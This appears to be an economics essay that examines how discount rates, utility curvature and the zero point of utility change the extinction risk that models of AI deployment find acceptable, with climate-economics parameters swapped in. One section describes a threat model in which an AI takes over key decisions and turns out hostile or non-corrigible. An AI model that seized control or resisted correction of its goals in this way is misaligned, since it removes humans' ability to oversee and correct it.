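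- If ρ is 1%, the permanent loss is worth 5/0.01 = 500 units. A 1% chance of avoiding it is worth 5 units, more than the 2 units lost by waiting, so society should wait.
- If ρ is 5%, the loss is worth 100 units and the chance of avoiding it is worth 1 unit. Society should adopt the technology now.

Growth can reverse the second answer. If the harm grows by 4% a year because the technology becomes more powerful, a ρ of 5% discounts it at a net rate of only 1%. The loss is again worth 500 units, so waiting is again better. This example is much simpler than Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but it helps explain one of their more surprising findings: faster growth can justify slower adoption when the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

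These theoretical results concern the direction of policy and do not depend on a particular value of ρ. A regulator deciding how many years to wait would need a value, and would have to base it on either savers' behaviour or an ethical argument.

### A climate model with an AI sector

Climate economists are more used to treating the discount rate as disputed, and some of them now model AI. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE. They test three discount rates, including one from philosophers, so readers can see how the choice of approach affects the results.

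Ye and colleagues consider two futures. In the modest one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows at about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the transformative one, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without AI, growth in DICE slows to 1.8%. If governments do little to cut emissions, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the modest case and 0.8°C in the transformative case. The resulting climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and about a quarter in the transformative case. With the best carbon tax, they cancel less than 4% in either case.

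Ye and colleagues compare costs and gains from different decades by converting them into an equivalent permanent change in consumption. Discounting affects this comparison because much of the warming comes late in the century. The model does not include extinction, so Ye and colleagues can test discount rates without assigning a value to life.

AI also makes a single discount rate a poor substitute for separate values of ρ and γ. Two of the pairs that matched Nordhaus's interest rate, ρ = 1.5% with γ = 2 and ρ = 3.5% with γ = 1, still give nearly the same discount rate in the modest case, where growth is 2.1%, but they give 9.7% and 7.6% when growth is 4.1%.

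## How far do the conclusions move when the parameters are exchanged?

Replacing Nordhaus's discount parameters with Stern's raised the optimal carbon price in DICE tenfold. The same replacement in Jones's model of AI raises the acceptable extinction risk from about 4% to about 75%. The parameters that imply more caution about the climate therefore imply accepting more risk from AI. Most of the increase in acceptable risk comes from the change in utility curvature, γ, and Jones's results show how much γ matters even when the discount rate is held fixed.

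### The simple model

In the opening model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, where ρ cancels out, the planner decides how many years to run the AI. If each year of use raises consumption by g and carries an extinction risk of h, the planner should stop when

v = g/h

With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10. Today a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10. How long that takes depends on γ.

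With log utility, v equals 6 + ln c, so ln c has to rise from 0 to 4. Consumption is then e⁴, or about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level. Jones reports these results for a yearly risk of 1%:

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk accepted |
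|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/h falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. Under log utility, doubling the yearly risk reduces the total risk the planner accepts from 33% to zero. Jones describes both the 1% and the 2% as "completely made up", so the 33% is only an illustration.

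The gap between the results for log utility and γ = 2 is more robust than either result. If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, the log-utility planner runs the AI for 940 years and accepts a total risk of 61%, while the planner with γ = 2 stops after 27 years and accepts less than 3%. Across all combinations of growth and yearly risk, the total risk accepted can approach 63% under log utility but never exceeds about 5.4% with γ = 2.

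Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to take the gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%. Under log utility the two limits are closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%.

These calculations do not extend to very poor people. With γ = 2 and v = 6 for the average American, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Under the formula, any life below that level counts as worse than death, although many people in poor countries live on less. The parameters describe how Americans trade money for safety, and a planner for the whole world would need a different zero point.

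### Why the discount rate cancels

The discount rate drops out of the simple model only because the economy stops growing once the AI is off. Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of Jones's model, lets consumption grow at 2% a year without the AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. With log utility, the planner then stops when

h × (v + g₀/ρ) = g − g₀

where g₀ is growth without the AI. On the right-hand side, the AI gets credit only for the 8 percentage points of growth that it adds. On the left, extinction now destroys the benefits of ordinary growth as well as people's current standard of living, and those benefits are worth more when ρ is low.

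Houlden sets γ to 1.01, which makes utility nearly logarithmic. With 10% growth, a yearly risk of 1% and a discount rate of 5%, allowing for ordinary growth shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. At a discount rate of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on. The cancellation of ρ is therefore specific to one simplified case and gives no general reason to ignore discounting.

### The richer model

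Jones's richer model is the deploy-or-not choice between 2% and 10% growth, where the effective discount rate R does matter. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, the discounted sum of utility per person alive today is

U = ū/R − [1/(γ − 1)] × 1/[R + (γ − 1)g]

The term ū/R is what the future would be worth if everyone were already at the utility ceiling. The formula then subtracts the shortfall from that ceiling, and this shortfall shrinks faster when growth is faster.

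With γ = 2 and Jones's R of 2%, the sum is 350 − 25 = 325 without the AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones also calculates the cutoff for a singularity, which in his model means that AI delivers infinite consumption immediately:

| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

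Stanford GSB Insights (2024), the business school's magazine, quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true if γ is 2 or 3, because people growing richer at 10% a year soon get close to the ceiling on utility. But with nearly log utility, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by 58 percentage points.

The percentages in the table come from the 2023 working paper, and Jones revised the richer model before publishing the article in 2024. In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives the published findings as 33% with log utility and 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. The log result hardly changed, but the result for γ = 2 is less than half the working paper's 4.9%. The slides do not list the discount rates behind the new figure. More weight on the future could explain the drop,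 since the working paper's formula gives a cutoff below 2% for γ = 2 when R is below about 0.4%.

### Exchanging Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters

The next table shows new calculations that use the climate economists' parameters in Jones's working-paper formula, which he did not do himself. They assume that v is 6, the population is constant and AI has no effect on death rates. As in his main case, growth is 2% without the AI and 10% with it.

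| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1% | 75% (Stern) | 0.5% |
| ρ = 1.5% | 42% | 4.3% (Nordhaus) |

The arithmetic is simplest for Stern's parameters. Under log utility, consumption growth at rate g adds g to utility every year, so utility t years from now is 6 + gt. The discounted sum of utility over all years is 6/R + g/R².

- Without the AI, the sum is 6/0.001 + 0.02/0.001² = 6,000 + 20,000 = 26,000.
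- With the AI, it is 6,000 + 100,000 = 106,000.
- The cutoff is 1 − 26,000/106,000, or about 75%.

Stern's parameters favor caution about the climate because his low discount rate gives a large weight to damage in the distant future. They give the distant future the same weight in the AI model, but a planner with log utility expects that future to be far better with AI than without it. His low curvature of utility keeps the welfare of richer future people from being discounted in climate economics, but in the AI model it makes their extra wealth worth a large risk.

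Changing γ alone moves the cutoff more than changing ρ alone. Starting from Stern's pair, raising γ to 2 reduces the cutoff from 75% to 0.5%, while raising ρ to Nordhaus's 1.5% reduces it only to 42%.

The effect of ρ also changes direction with γ. Lowering ρ from 1.5% to 0.1% raises the cutoff under log utility (γ = 1) but reduces it to about an eighth when γ is 2.

Under log utility, the AI's advantage keeps growing. After a century, utility is 16 with the AI and 8 without it, and after a thousand years it is 106 and 26. A patient planner gives these distant years more weight and so has more to gain from deployment. Utility rises five times as fast with the AI, so as ρ approaches zero, the future with AI becomes worth five times the future without it, and the cutoff approaches 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

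With γ = 2, the AI's advantage fades. After a century, utility is 7.00 with the AI and 6.86 without it, because ordinary growth has also brought people close to the ceiling. With no discounting, the benefit of faster growth over all future years adds up to only 1/0.02 − 1/0.10 = 40 units of utility, less than seven years of life at today's standard of 6 units a year. A lower ρ can't raise the benefit above 40 units, but it raises the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Without the AI, that future is worth about 440 units at ρ = 1.5% and about 6,950 at ρ = 0.1%.

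Jones finds the same result for singularities. With bounded utility and no change in death rates, the cutoff falls to zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero, because no finite gain can justify risking an infinite future.

### How fragile is Stern's 75%?

Stern's high cutoff depends on γ being almost exactly 1. If ρ stays at 0.1%, the cutoff drops from 75% to 16% when γ rises to 1.1, and to 1.8% when γ rises to 1.5. Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% makes the decline less steep, with cutoffs of 28% at γ = 1.1 and about 10% at γ = 1.5.

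At γ = 1.1, utility has a ceiling of 16 units, compared with 6 today. The ceiling barely affects an impatient planner's choice because people take so long to approach it. A planner with ρ = 0.1% gives much more weight to the later years, when people are near the ceiling and AI adds little. The more patient planner accepts the larger risk only if γ is below about 1.04.

Growiec and Prettner used a range from 0.7 to 2 to cover the reasonable estimates of γ, so the evidence can hardly distinguish 1 from 1.1. In climate economics, that difference would barely matter, because with growth of 2% it changes the Ramsey discount rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Log utility is therefore defensible as a convenient approximation for carbon prices but not for extinction risk.

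Other parameters from the climate debate give a similarly wide range of cutoffs in the same calculation:

- The median answers in Drupp and colleagues' survey of discounting experts, ρ = 0.5% and γ = 1, give about 62%.
- Nordhaus's 2016 parameters, ρ = 1.5% and γ = 1.45, give about 11%, compared with 4.3% for the ones he used in 2007.
- The US Environmental Protection Agency's parameters, ρ = 0.2% and γ = 1.24, give about 9%.
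- Stern's ρ with γ = 3, a value in the range Dasgupta favoured, gives about 0.15%.

The agency's parameters are much closer to Stern's than to those Nordhaus used in 2007, yet its cutoff is much closer to Nordhaus's. The cutoffs for Stern and Dasgupta differ even more, although both thought ρ should be near zero. Their disagreement about how much weight to give inequality is enough to move the acceptable risk from three in four to about one in 700.

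None of these economists proposed these values for a decision about extinction. The survey respondents recommended parameters for ordinary public projects, and because the median of each parameter was taken separately, the medians together may not match any one expert's view.

### Three parameter pairs that match one market return

A defender of the descriptive approach could object that the exchange mixes up two methods. Stern's pair does not fit market returns of 5.5%, so someone who calibrates descriptively would never have considered it. Restricting the choice to pairs that fit that return narrows the range of cutoffs, but the range remains very wide.

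| ρ | γ | Value of the future without AI | Gain from faster growth | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 | 188 | 65 | 26% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 438 | 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 6,571 | 13 | 0.2% |

All three pairs give an interest rate of 5.5% at 2% growth. In all three, a person today has 6 units of utility and would give up the same share of consumption for a small reduction in the risk of death. So neither the interest rate nor the value of a statistical life in the United States today can show which pair is right.

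The pairs imply the same interest rates because a lower ρ offsets a higher γ. For extinction, the two changes reinforce each other. Further down the table, a lower ρ makes the future more valuable, so extinction destroys more value, and a higher γ makes additional consumption less valuable, so faster growth adds less.

In DICE, keeping Stern's ρ and raising γ to match market returns brought the carbon price back to Nordhaus's level. In the AI model, however, the same adjustment lowers the cutoff from Stern's 75% to 0.2%, about a twentieth of Nordhaus's 4.3%.

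Whether this range matters for the decision depends on how dangerous AI is. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer harsimony (2024), compiles estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and reports a median of 25%. The compilation is informal, and people who give such estimates do not always mean extinction. At a 25% risk, the planner with log utility would deploy the AI by a narrow margin, and the other two would refuse. At a 1% risk, the first two planners would deploy and the third would refuse. All three would agree only if the risk were below 0.2% or above 26%.

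More evidence about behaviour could narrow the choice. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises slowly if γ is 1 and quickly if γ is 2 or more, so comparing what rich and poor people pay for safety would help distinguish the pairs. But such a comparison covers only the incomes people have today, whereas the case for running a large risk under log utility depends on utility continuing to rise when people are hundreds or thousands of times richer.

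### When AI also reduces death rates

In the results so far, AI's only benefit is higher consumption, and additional consumption loses value quickly when γ is high. Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases and cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the cutoff then rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

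Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units because, to an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths. The planner can therefore compare the two risks directly. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes this as trading lives against lives rather than against consumption. The ceiling on utility has little effect on such a trade, which is why the results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close.

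Less discounting makes the effect much stronger. The next table gives Jones's cutoffs for AI that delivers infinite consumption, at effective discount rates of 2% (standard) and 0.55% (low) before any change in the death rate.

| γ | Standard discounting, same death rate | Standard discounting, half the death rate | Low discounting, same death rate | Low discounting, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
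| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

With γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future triples the cutoff. According to Jones, the cutoffs with 10% growth are very similar.

### The role of population growth

Population growth produces most of this result. Jones holds the birth rate constant when the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, so AI permanently adds half a percentage point to yearly population growth. After a century, the population is 65% larger than it would otherwise have been, and after a thousand years it is almost 150 times larger.

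In the formula, this growth reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of a future at a constant standard of living from 50 to about 67 years of present welfare. The planner would accept an extinction risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, for that gain alone. Faster consumption growth accounts for the remaining 4 points of the 29%.

With low discounting, the effective rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, and the value of the future rises from 182 to 2,000 years of present welfare. The cutoff is then at least 1 − 182/2,000, or 91%.

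If births fell along with deaths, AI would not change population growth, the effective discount rate would stay at 2% and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. The formula adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so one person living for 200 years counts the same as two people living for 100 years each, one after the other. Longer lives therefore add to welfare only by increasing the number of people alive at the same time.

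Jones anticipates the concern about permanent population growth and offers another example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles the length of their lives. The population then doubles and stops growing, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. The result therefore does not require endless growth, but it still requires the population to double and assumes that a world with twice as many people is twice as good.

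Harsimony questions why an AI able to double lifespans would leave the birth rate unchanged, and rewrites the model in terms of total population growth. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth after AI, reaching 100% when that growth equals ρ. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, harsimony calculates an acceptable risk of 52%. This falls to 8% if each addition to the population counts for less than the one before, much as γ makes extra consumption count for less. The mortality result therefore depends on a further ethical parameter, the curvature of welfare in the number of people, which Jones implicitly sets to zero.

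The climate parameters also give different cutoffs once AI reduces deaths. Suppose births stay at 1% of the population a year, so that the population would be constant without the AI. With 10% growth, halving the death rate then raises the cutoff for Nordhaus's pair from 4.3% to about 37%. With Stern's ρ of 0.1%, the resulting population growth of 0.5% exceeds pure time preference, so the value of the future with AI becomes infinite. The planner would then accept any risk short of certain extinction, whether γ is 1 or 2. With γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 0.5% to 100%.

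### Separating personal and social discounting

Jones's revised model uses one rate for how people discount their own later years and another for how the planner discounts the welfare of later generations, which removes the extreme results. In Jones's summary of the published article, halving the death rate justifies a risk of about 25% even with γ = 3, and the conclusion still holds if the social discount rate falls to zero.

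Suppose people discount their own future at 1% a year and face a death rate of 1% a year. At a constant standard of living, a life is worth 1/(1% + 1%) = 50 years of present welfare at birth. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, it is worth 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67 years. The ratio of these two values again gives a cutoff of 25%. The planner's discount rate determines how much each generation counts. As long as AI does not change the number of births, this rate scales the totals with and without AI equally, so it cancels out, as ρ did in the simple model.

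The cutoff still depends on the personal rate. If people did not discount their own later years, doubling their lifespans would double the value of each life, and the cutoff would be 50%. At a personal rate of 3%, it would be 12.5%. A descriptive economist could estimate this rate from how people save and look after their health, leaving the planner's rate to ethical argument. The working paper uses a single ρ, so it cannot set the two rates separately. Its cutoffs above 90% come from applying a rate chosen for future generations to the years within a person's own life as well.

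## What changes if extinction comes later, or survival is valued differently?

Jones's cutoffs assume that the danger from AI is over at deployment and that a year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner change both assumptions. In their model, extinction can also come on a known later date or through a yearly hazard that builds up as the economy grows, and they set the zero point of utility at bare subsistence instead of deriving it from what people pay for safety. At γ = 2, the extinction probability they find tolerable is thousands of times smaller than Jones's.

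### Early and late extinction

The paper, which Growiec lists as published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, begins with a chain of four events. Transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is non-corrigible, so that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light. The overall probability of doom is then

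p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first term (extinction right after the takeover) is 12.5% and the second (extinction some time later) is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

In the model, very fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back an automated economy. After a takeover, growth could approach the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, which has historically been 20% to 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner expect powerful AI under human control to raise growth somewhat too, but their calculations use 1.75% growth for every future without a takeover. This makes the risky option look slightly better than it should. For example, with log utility, ρ = 3% and 30% growth after a takeover, raising the safe growth rate from 1.75% to 5% would lower the tolerable probability of immediate extinction from 45% to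 40%.

Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or u(C) = ln C when γ = 1

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Apart from its scale and its zero point, this is the same curve that Jones uses.

### Extinction at once

In the case closest to Jones's, humanity either dies out at the moment of takeover or survives indefinitely. The table shows the risk cutoffs with 30% growth.

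| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

One passage of the paper gives the cutoff for ρ = 3% and γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%. The figure should be 0.28%, which the paper uses in its discussion of the results and lists in its table as the fraction 0.0028.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this under log utility, but at γ = 2 a lower discount rate (ρ) almost always reduces the highest risk the population would accept.

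The reason is the same as in Jones's model, where the AI's advantage keeps growing under log utility but fades when utility has a ceiling. With a ceiling, the AI's benefits are largest in the middle years, after consumption has grown but before ordinary growth catches up. A very impatient planner gives those years little weight, while a very patient one gives more weight to the distant future, when the main difference AI still makes is the chance that nobody is alive.

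For γ above 1, the cutoff is highest when ρ is about (γ − 1) × √(g₀g₁), where g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates without and with the AI. If g₁ is 30%, the peak is at ρ = 3.6% for γ = 1.5 and 7.2% for γ = 2. More patience (a lower ρ) lowers the cutoff if ρ is below the peak and raises it if ρ is above. The one exception at γ = 2 occurs when g₁ is 5%, because the peak is then at about 3% and the cutoff is slightly higher at ρ = 3% than at 5%.

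### Extinction on a known date

In the second case, extinction is certain but comes later. The planner has to decide how many years of very fast growth would make up for the end of humanity. The next table gives the earliest extinction date the planner would accept, in years after the takeover, again with 30% growth.

| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 | 3,567 | 6,551 |
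| 1% | 85 | 613 | 1,186 |
| 3% | 42 | 196 | 379 |
| 5% | 30 | 118 | 225 |

Here more patience leads to more caution, whatever the value of γ. People are richer with the AI than without it until the extinction date, when they die. All the gains come before the losses, so any reduction in ρ gives the losses more weight relative to the gains.

When γ is above 1, the date follows almost exactly from the cutoff for immediate extinction. By the time humanity dies out, people have long been close to the utility ceiling. Losing everything after T years therefore destroys a share e^(−ρT) of the future's discounted value, and the planner accepts the loss if that share is no larger than the cutoff δ*. The earliest acceptable date is

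T = ln(1/δ*) / ρ

With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, the cutoff is 0.28%, and ln(1/0.0028) is about 5.9. Dividing by 0.03 gives 196 years. At ρ = 0.2%, the cutoff is 0.08% and the logarithm rises only to 7.1, but dividing by 0.002 gives 3,567 years. Most of the difference between the two dates comes from dividing by ρ.

The planner with ρ = 3% and γ = 1.5 would refuse a 1% chance of extinction today but accept certain extinction in 200 years. This combination is hard to defend ethically, and Ramsey would have rejected it, because it depends entirely on giving people two centuries from now less than 0.3% of the weight of people today. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, the planner would not accept certain extinction at any date, because an endless future has infinite value and a finite one does not.

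They also consider a case that combines the two timings, with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a further chance that a non-corrigible AI ends it after 50 years. With ρ = 3%, γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner would tolerate a probability of up to 1.2% for the later extinction, over four times the cutoff for immediate extinction. A 50-year delay raises the tolerable risk by a factor of about e^(50ρ), which is 12 for an impatient planner with ρ = 5% but only 1.1 for a patient one with ρ = 0.2%.

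At γ = 2 in this combined case, the planner accepts no chance of later extinction, because the 0.003% chance of immediate extinction already exceeds the total risk the planner would accept. The result therefore gives no information about the later risk.

Timing has the same effect on what the planner would pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate, for log utility, the share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove a risk from an AI that somebody will build anyway. With ρ = 3% and 30% growth, the planner would give up 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years and 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Raising ρ to 5% reduces the first figure to 27% but the second only to 81%. (These shares are less extreme than they look. At 30% growth, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so giving up 87.5% of it forever is like living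 seven years behind.)

### A hazard that rises with consumption

In the third case, the AI's side effects accumulate as the economy grows. Growiec and Prettner give pollution, engineered pathogens and the loss of human purpose as examples. They assume a yearly extinction hazard of

h = ε × ln C

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. Extinction is then certain eventually, and the planner has to judge how soon is too soon.

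With log utility, ρ = 3% and 30% growth, the planner accepts values of ε up to 0.00087. At that maximum, the extinction hazard starts at 0.9% a year and rises by about 0.026 percentage points each year, which implies a 55% chance of extinction within 50 years. Humanity would survive for 52 years on average.

For γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner report acceptable values of ε indistinguishable from zero, and they summarise the γ = 1.5 result as a recommendation never to develop such an AI. "Never" is too strong, because a small enough hazard must reduce welfare by less than growth raises it. In their preferred case of γ = 1.5, the highest acceptable ε is about 0.000004, which corresponds to a starting hazard of about 0.004% a year and an average survival time of roughly 1,100 years. Planners with γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 still disagree by a factor of about 200 on the acceptable hazard.

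Growiec and Prettner call time preference a double-edged sword in this case, because it reduces the weight on both the later danger and the later consumption. Under log utility and 30% growth, the effect on the danger is stronger, so lowering ρ from 5% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable ε from 0.00116 to 0.00006. They keep ρ constant however dangerous the world becomes, although in *The Paradox of Doom* they find that extinction risk makes people more impatient.

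They also try a hazard that levels off as the economy grows. In their preferred case, the planner would accept a long-run hazard of only 0.009% a year. When utility is near its ceiling, a small, lasting hazard h destroys about h/ρ of the future's value, so the acceptable hazard is roughly ρ times δ*, the cutoff for immediate extinction. For γ = 1.5, lowering ρ from 5% to 0.2% cuts the acceptable hazard from 0.015% to 0.00016% a year, a factor of over 90, while δ* falls by a factor of about 3.5. A planner's ρ therefore matters much more if AI makes the world permanently more dangerous than if the danger passes quickly.

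### When the sums are infinite

At γ = 0.7, total welfare is finite only if ρ exceeds 0.3 times the growth rate. That threshold is about 0.5% without the AI. With 30% growth it is 9%, which is higher than any value of ρ that Growiec and Prettner use.

For immediate extinction, this leaves only 3 of the 20 combinations of ρ and growth at γ = 0.7 with an ordinary cutoff. In 12 others, only the future with the AI has infinite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. In the other 5, where ρ is 0.2%, both futures have infinite value, so the model cannot compare them.

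With a known extinction date, the same infinities can lead to the opposite decision. At ρ = 0.2%, the safe future has infinite value while any future that ends has finite value, so the planner refuses the AI even if humanity would survive for a million years with it. At ρ = 1% and 30% growth, the planner accepts certain extinction after only 36 years. These jumps depend on which sums are infinite, so they are poor evidence about how much risk is reasonable.

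A lasting hazard can make the sums finite again, because it discounts the future just as ρ does. In the version where the hazard levels off, a planner with γ = 0.7, ρ = 3% and 30% growth accepts a long-run extinction hazard of 8.9% a year, or about 1 in 11.

### Why the two models differ by a factor of thousands

At γ = 2, Jones's cutoff for 10% growth is 4.9%. For the same γ and growth rate, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff at ρ = 3% is 0.00085%, more than 5,000 times smaller. Differences in discounting and in growth without the AI cannot explain this gap. Growiec and Prettner's cutoff at 10% growth changes only about fivefold across their whole range of ρ, from 0.2% to 5%.

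This happens because today's consumption is so far above the zero point of utility. Growiec and Prettner describe their starting point only as today's consumption level, but their tables imply that it is 47,000 times subsistence. That number is very close to American consumption per person in dollars, which was $46,576 a year in early 2024, according to FRED's *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2024), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If consumption did enter the calculation in dollars, the result depends on the unit of currency. Entering it in cents would make the cutoff at γ = 2 another hundred times smaller.

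With utility equal to zero at C = 1, the value of a year of life is

v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or v = ln C when γ = 1

When C = 47,000, v is about 11 under log utility and 47,000 at γ = 2. Jones instead holds v at 6 for every γ.

Setting v = 47,000 implies behaviour that nobody has observed. With γ = 2, a person who values life this highly would give up 82% of a year's consumption, about $38,000, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that year. A person with v = 6 would pay about $28.

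At γ = 2, the zero point also determines how much further utility can rise. Someone who consumes 47,000 times the zero-utility level already has 99.998% of the maximum utility, so even infinite consumption would add only the remaining 0.002%. In Jones's calibration, people today have six sevenths of the maximum, which leaves about 14%, nearly 7,000 times as much room as in the other model.

For γ above 1, a useful approximation separates the roles of the parameters:

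δ* ≈ K / (1 + (γ − 1)v)

Here K is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on ρ, γ and the two growth rates. Discounting affects only K, while the value of survival affects only the denominator.

The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's 30% growth and ρ = 3% and changes only the zero point, so that a year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption. It shows how this affects the cutoff for immediate extinction and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction.

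| γ | Published v | Published cutoff | Cutoff if v = 6 | Published date | Date if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% | 42 years | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years | 63 years |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% | 379 years | 85 years |

Under log utility, the zero point matters little, because faster growth adds a great deal of utility wherever zero is set. At γ = 2, moving the zero point changes the cutoff by a factor of nearly 7,000. The acceptable date changes much less, from 379 years to 85, because it depends on the logarithm of the cutoff.

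### The zero point as a third parameter

The zero point of utility is therefore a third preference parameter that economists can set descriptively or prescriptively, like ρ and γ. Climate economists can usually ignore it, but it can matter more than ρ in a model of extinction with γ above 1.

Jones sets the value of survival descriptively. For v to be 6 at average American consumption of about $46,600, utility has to reach zero at about $115 a year under log utility, $2,900 at γ = 1.5 and $6,700 at γ = 2. Since many people live on less than $6,700 a year and still take care to stay alive, a γ of 2 may be too high for comparing very different standards of living, or a single utility curve may not fit people at all income levels.

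Growiec and Prettner put the zero point at subsistence mainly for a technical reason, to keep the utility of the living from falling below that of the dead. They do not argue that a life at subsistence is ethically no better than no life.

Someone could make that ethical argument, but would need a realistic figure for subsistence. With subsistence at an illustrative $1,000 a year, a year of life for the average American would be worth about 4 years of consumption under log utility, 12 at γ = 1.5 and 46 at γ = 2. With 30% growth and ρ = 3%, the corresponding cutoffs would be 68%, 9% and 1.2%. The cutoff at γ = 2 is still strict, but about a thousand times higher than the published one.

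The subsistence level, γ and the value of a year of life (v) cannot all be chosen freely. If utility is zero at $1,000 a year and v is 6, γ has to be about 1.2, and the cutoff is then about 29%. Using γ = 2 would require changing the subsistence level or v.

Observed behaviour can't fully determine the zero point either. Wages for dangerous work show what people would give up to prolong their own lives. In these models, the number estimated from those wages also determines how good it is that future generations exist, which the wages don't measure. Using one number for both purposes is an ethical decision, even when the number comes from market data.

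The choice affects the practical advice in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case of γ = 1.5. They cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the risk of human extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. If that whole risk arose at the moment of takeover, the planner would refuse the AI under the published cutoff of 0.28% but accept it under the 16% cutoff that follows from Jones's value of life. If the risk were instead 10% to 25%, the range of estimates they attribute to industry leaders, the planner might refuse even under the 16% cutoff.

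## Is extinction risk counted twice?

With a constant population, a utility discount rate ρ and a yearly extinction hazard h, a planner gives welfare t years from now the weight e^(−(ρ+h)t). This is correct only if ρ excludes the risk measured by h. If ρ already includes a chance of extinction and the modeller adds an AI hazard, the planner discounts for the same risk twice.

Suppose that AI accounts for 0.06 percentage points of the 0.1% annual extinction risk that Stern assumed. A modeller who keeps 0.1% as ρ and adds an AI hazard of 0.06% discounts at 0.16% a year. Welfare a thousand years from now then counts for 20% as much as welfare today, instead of the 37% it would count for at Stern's rate.

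### Where the overlap comes from

The overlap is easiest to see in Stern's 0.1%, which is entirely an allowance for extinction. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) set out the theory behind it in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*. They treat people in all generations equally, given that their generation comes to exist, so they weight each generation's welfare by that generation's chance of existing.

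Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that the extinction process is exogenous, meaning that it does not depend on what the planner does. That assumption suits a meteorite but not an AI that the planner can decide not to deploy, because the risk of extinction then differs between deploying and not deploying, while ρ is the same for both.

The overlap is harder to see when economists infer ρ from behaviour. People who doubt they will live to enjoy their savings save less, and an economist may mistake that doubt for impatience. Investors who expect a catastrophe also push up market interest rates, so a ρ fitted to those rates could unintentionally include some AI risk.

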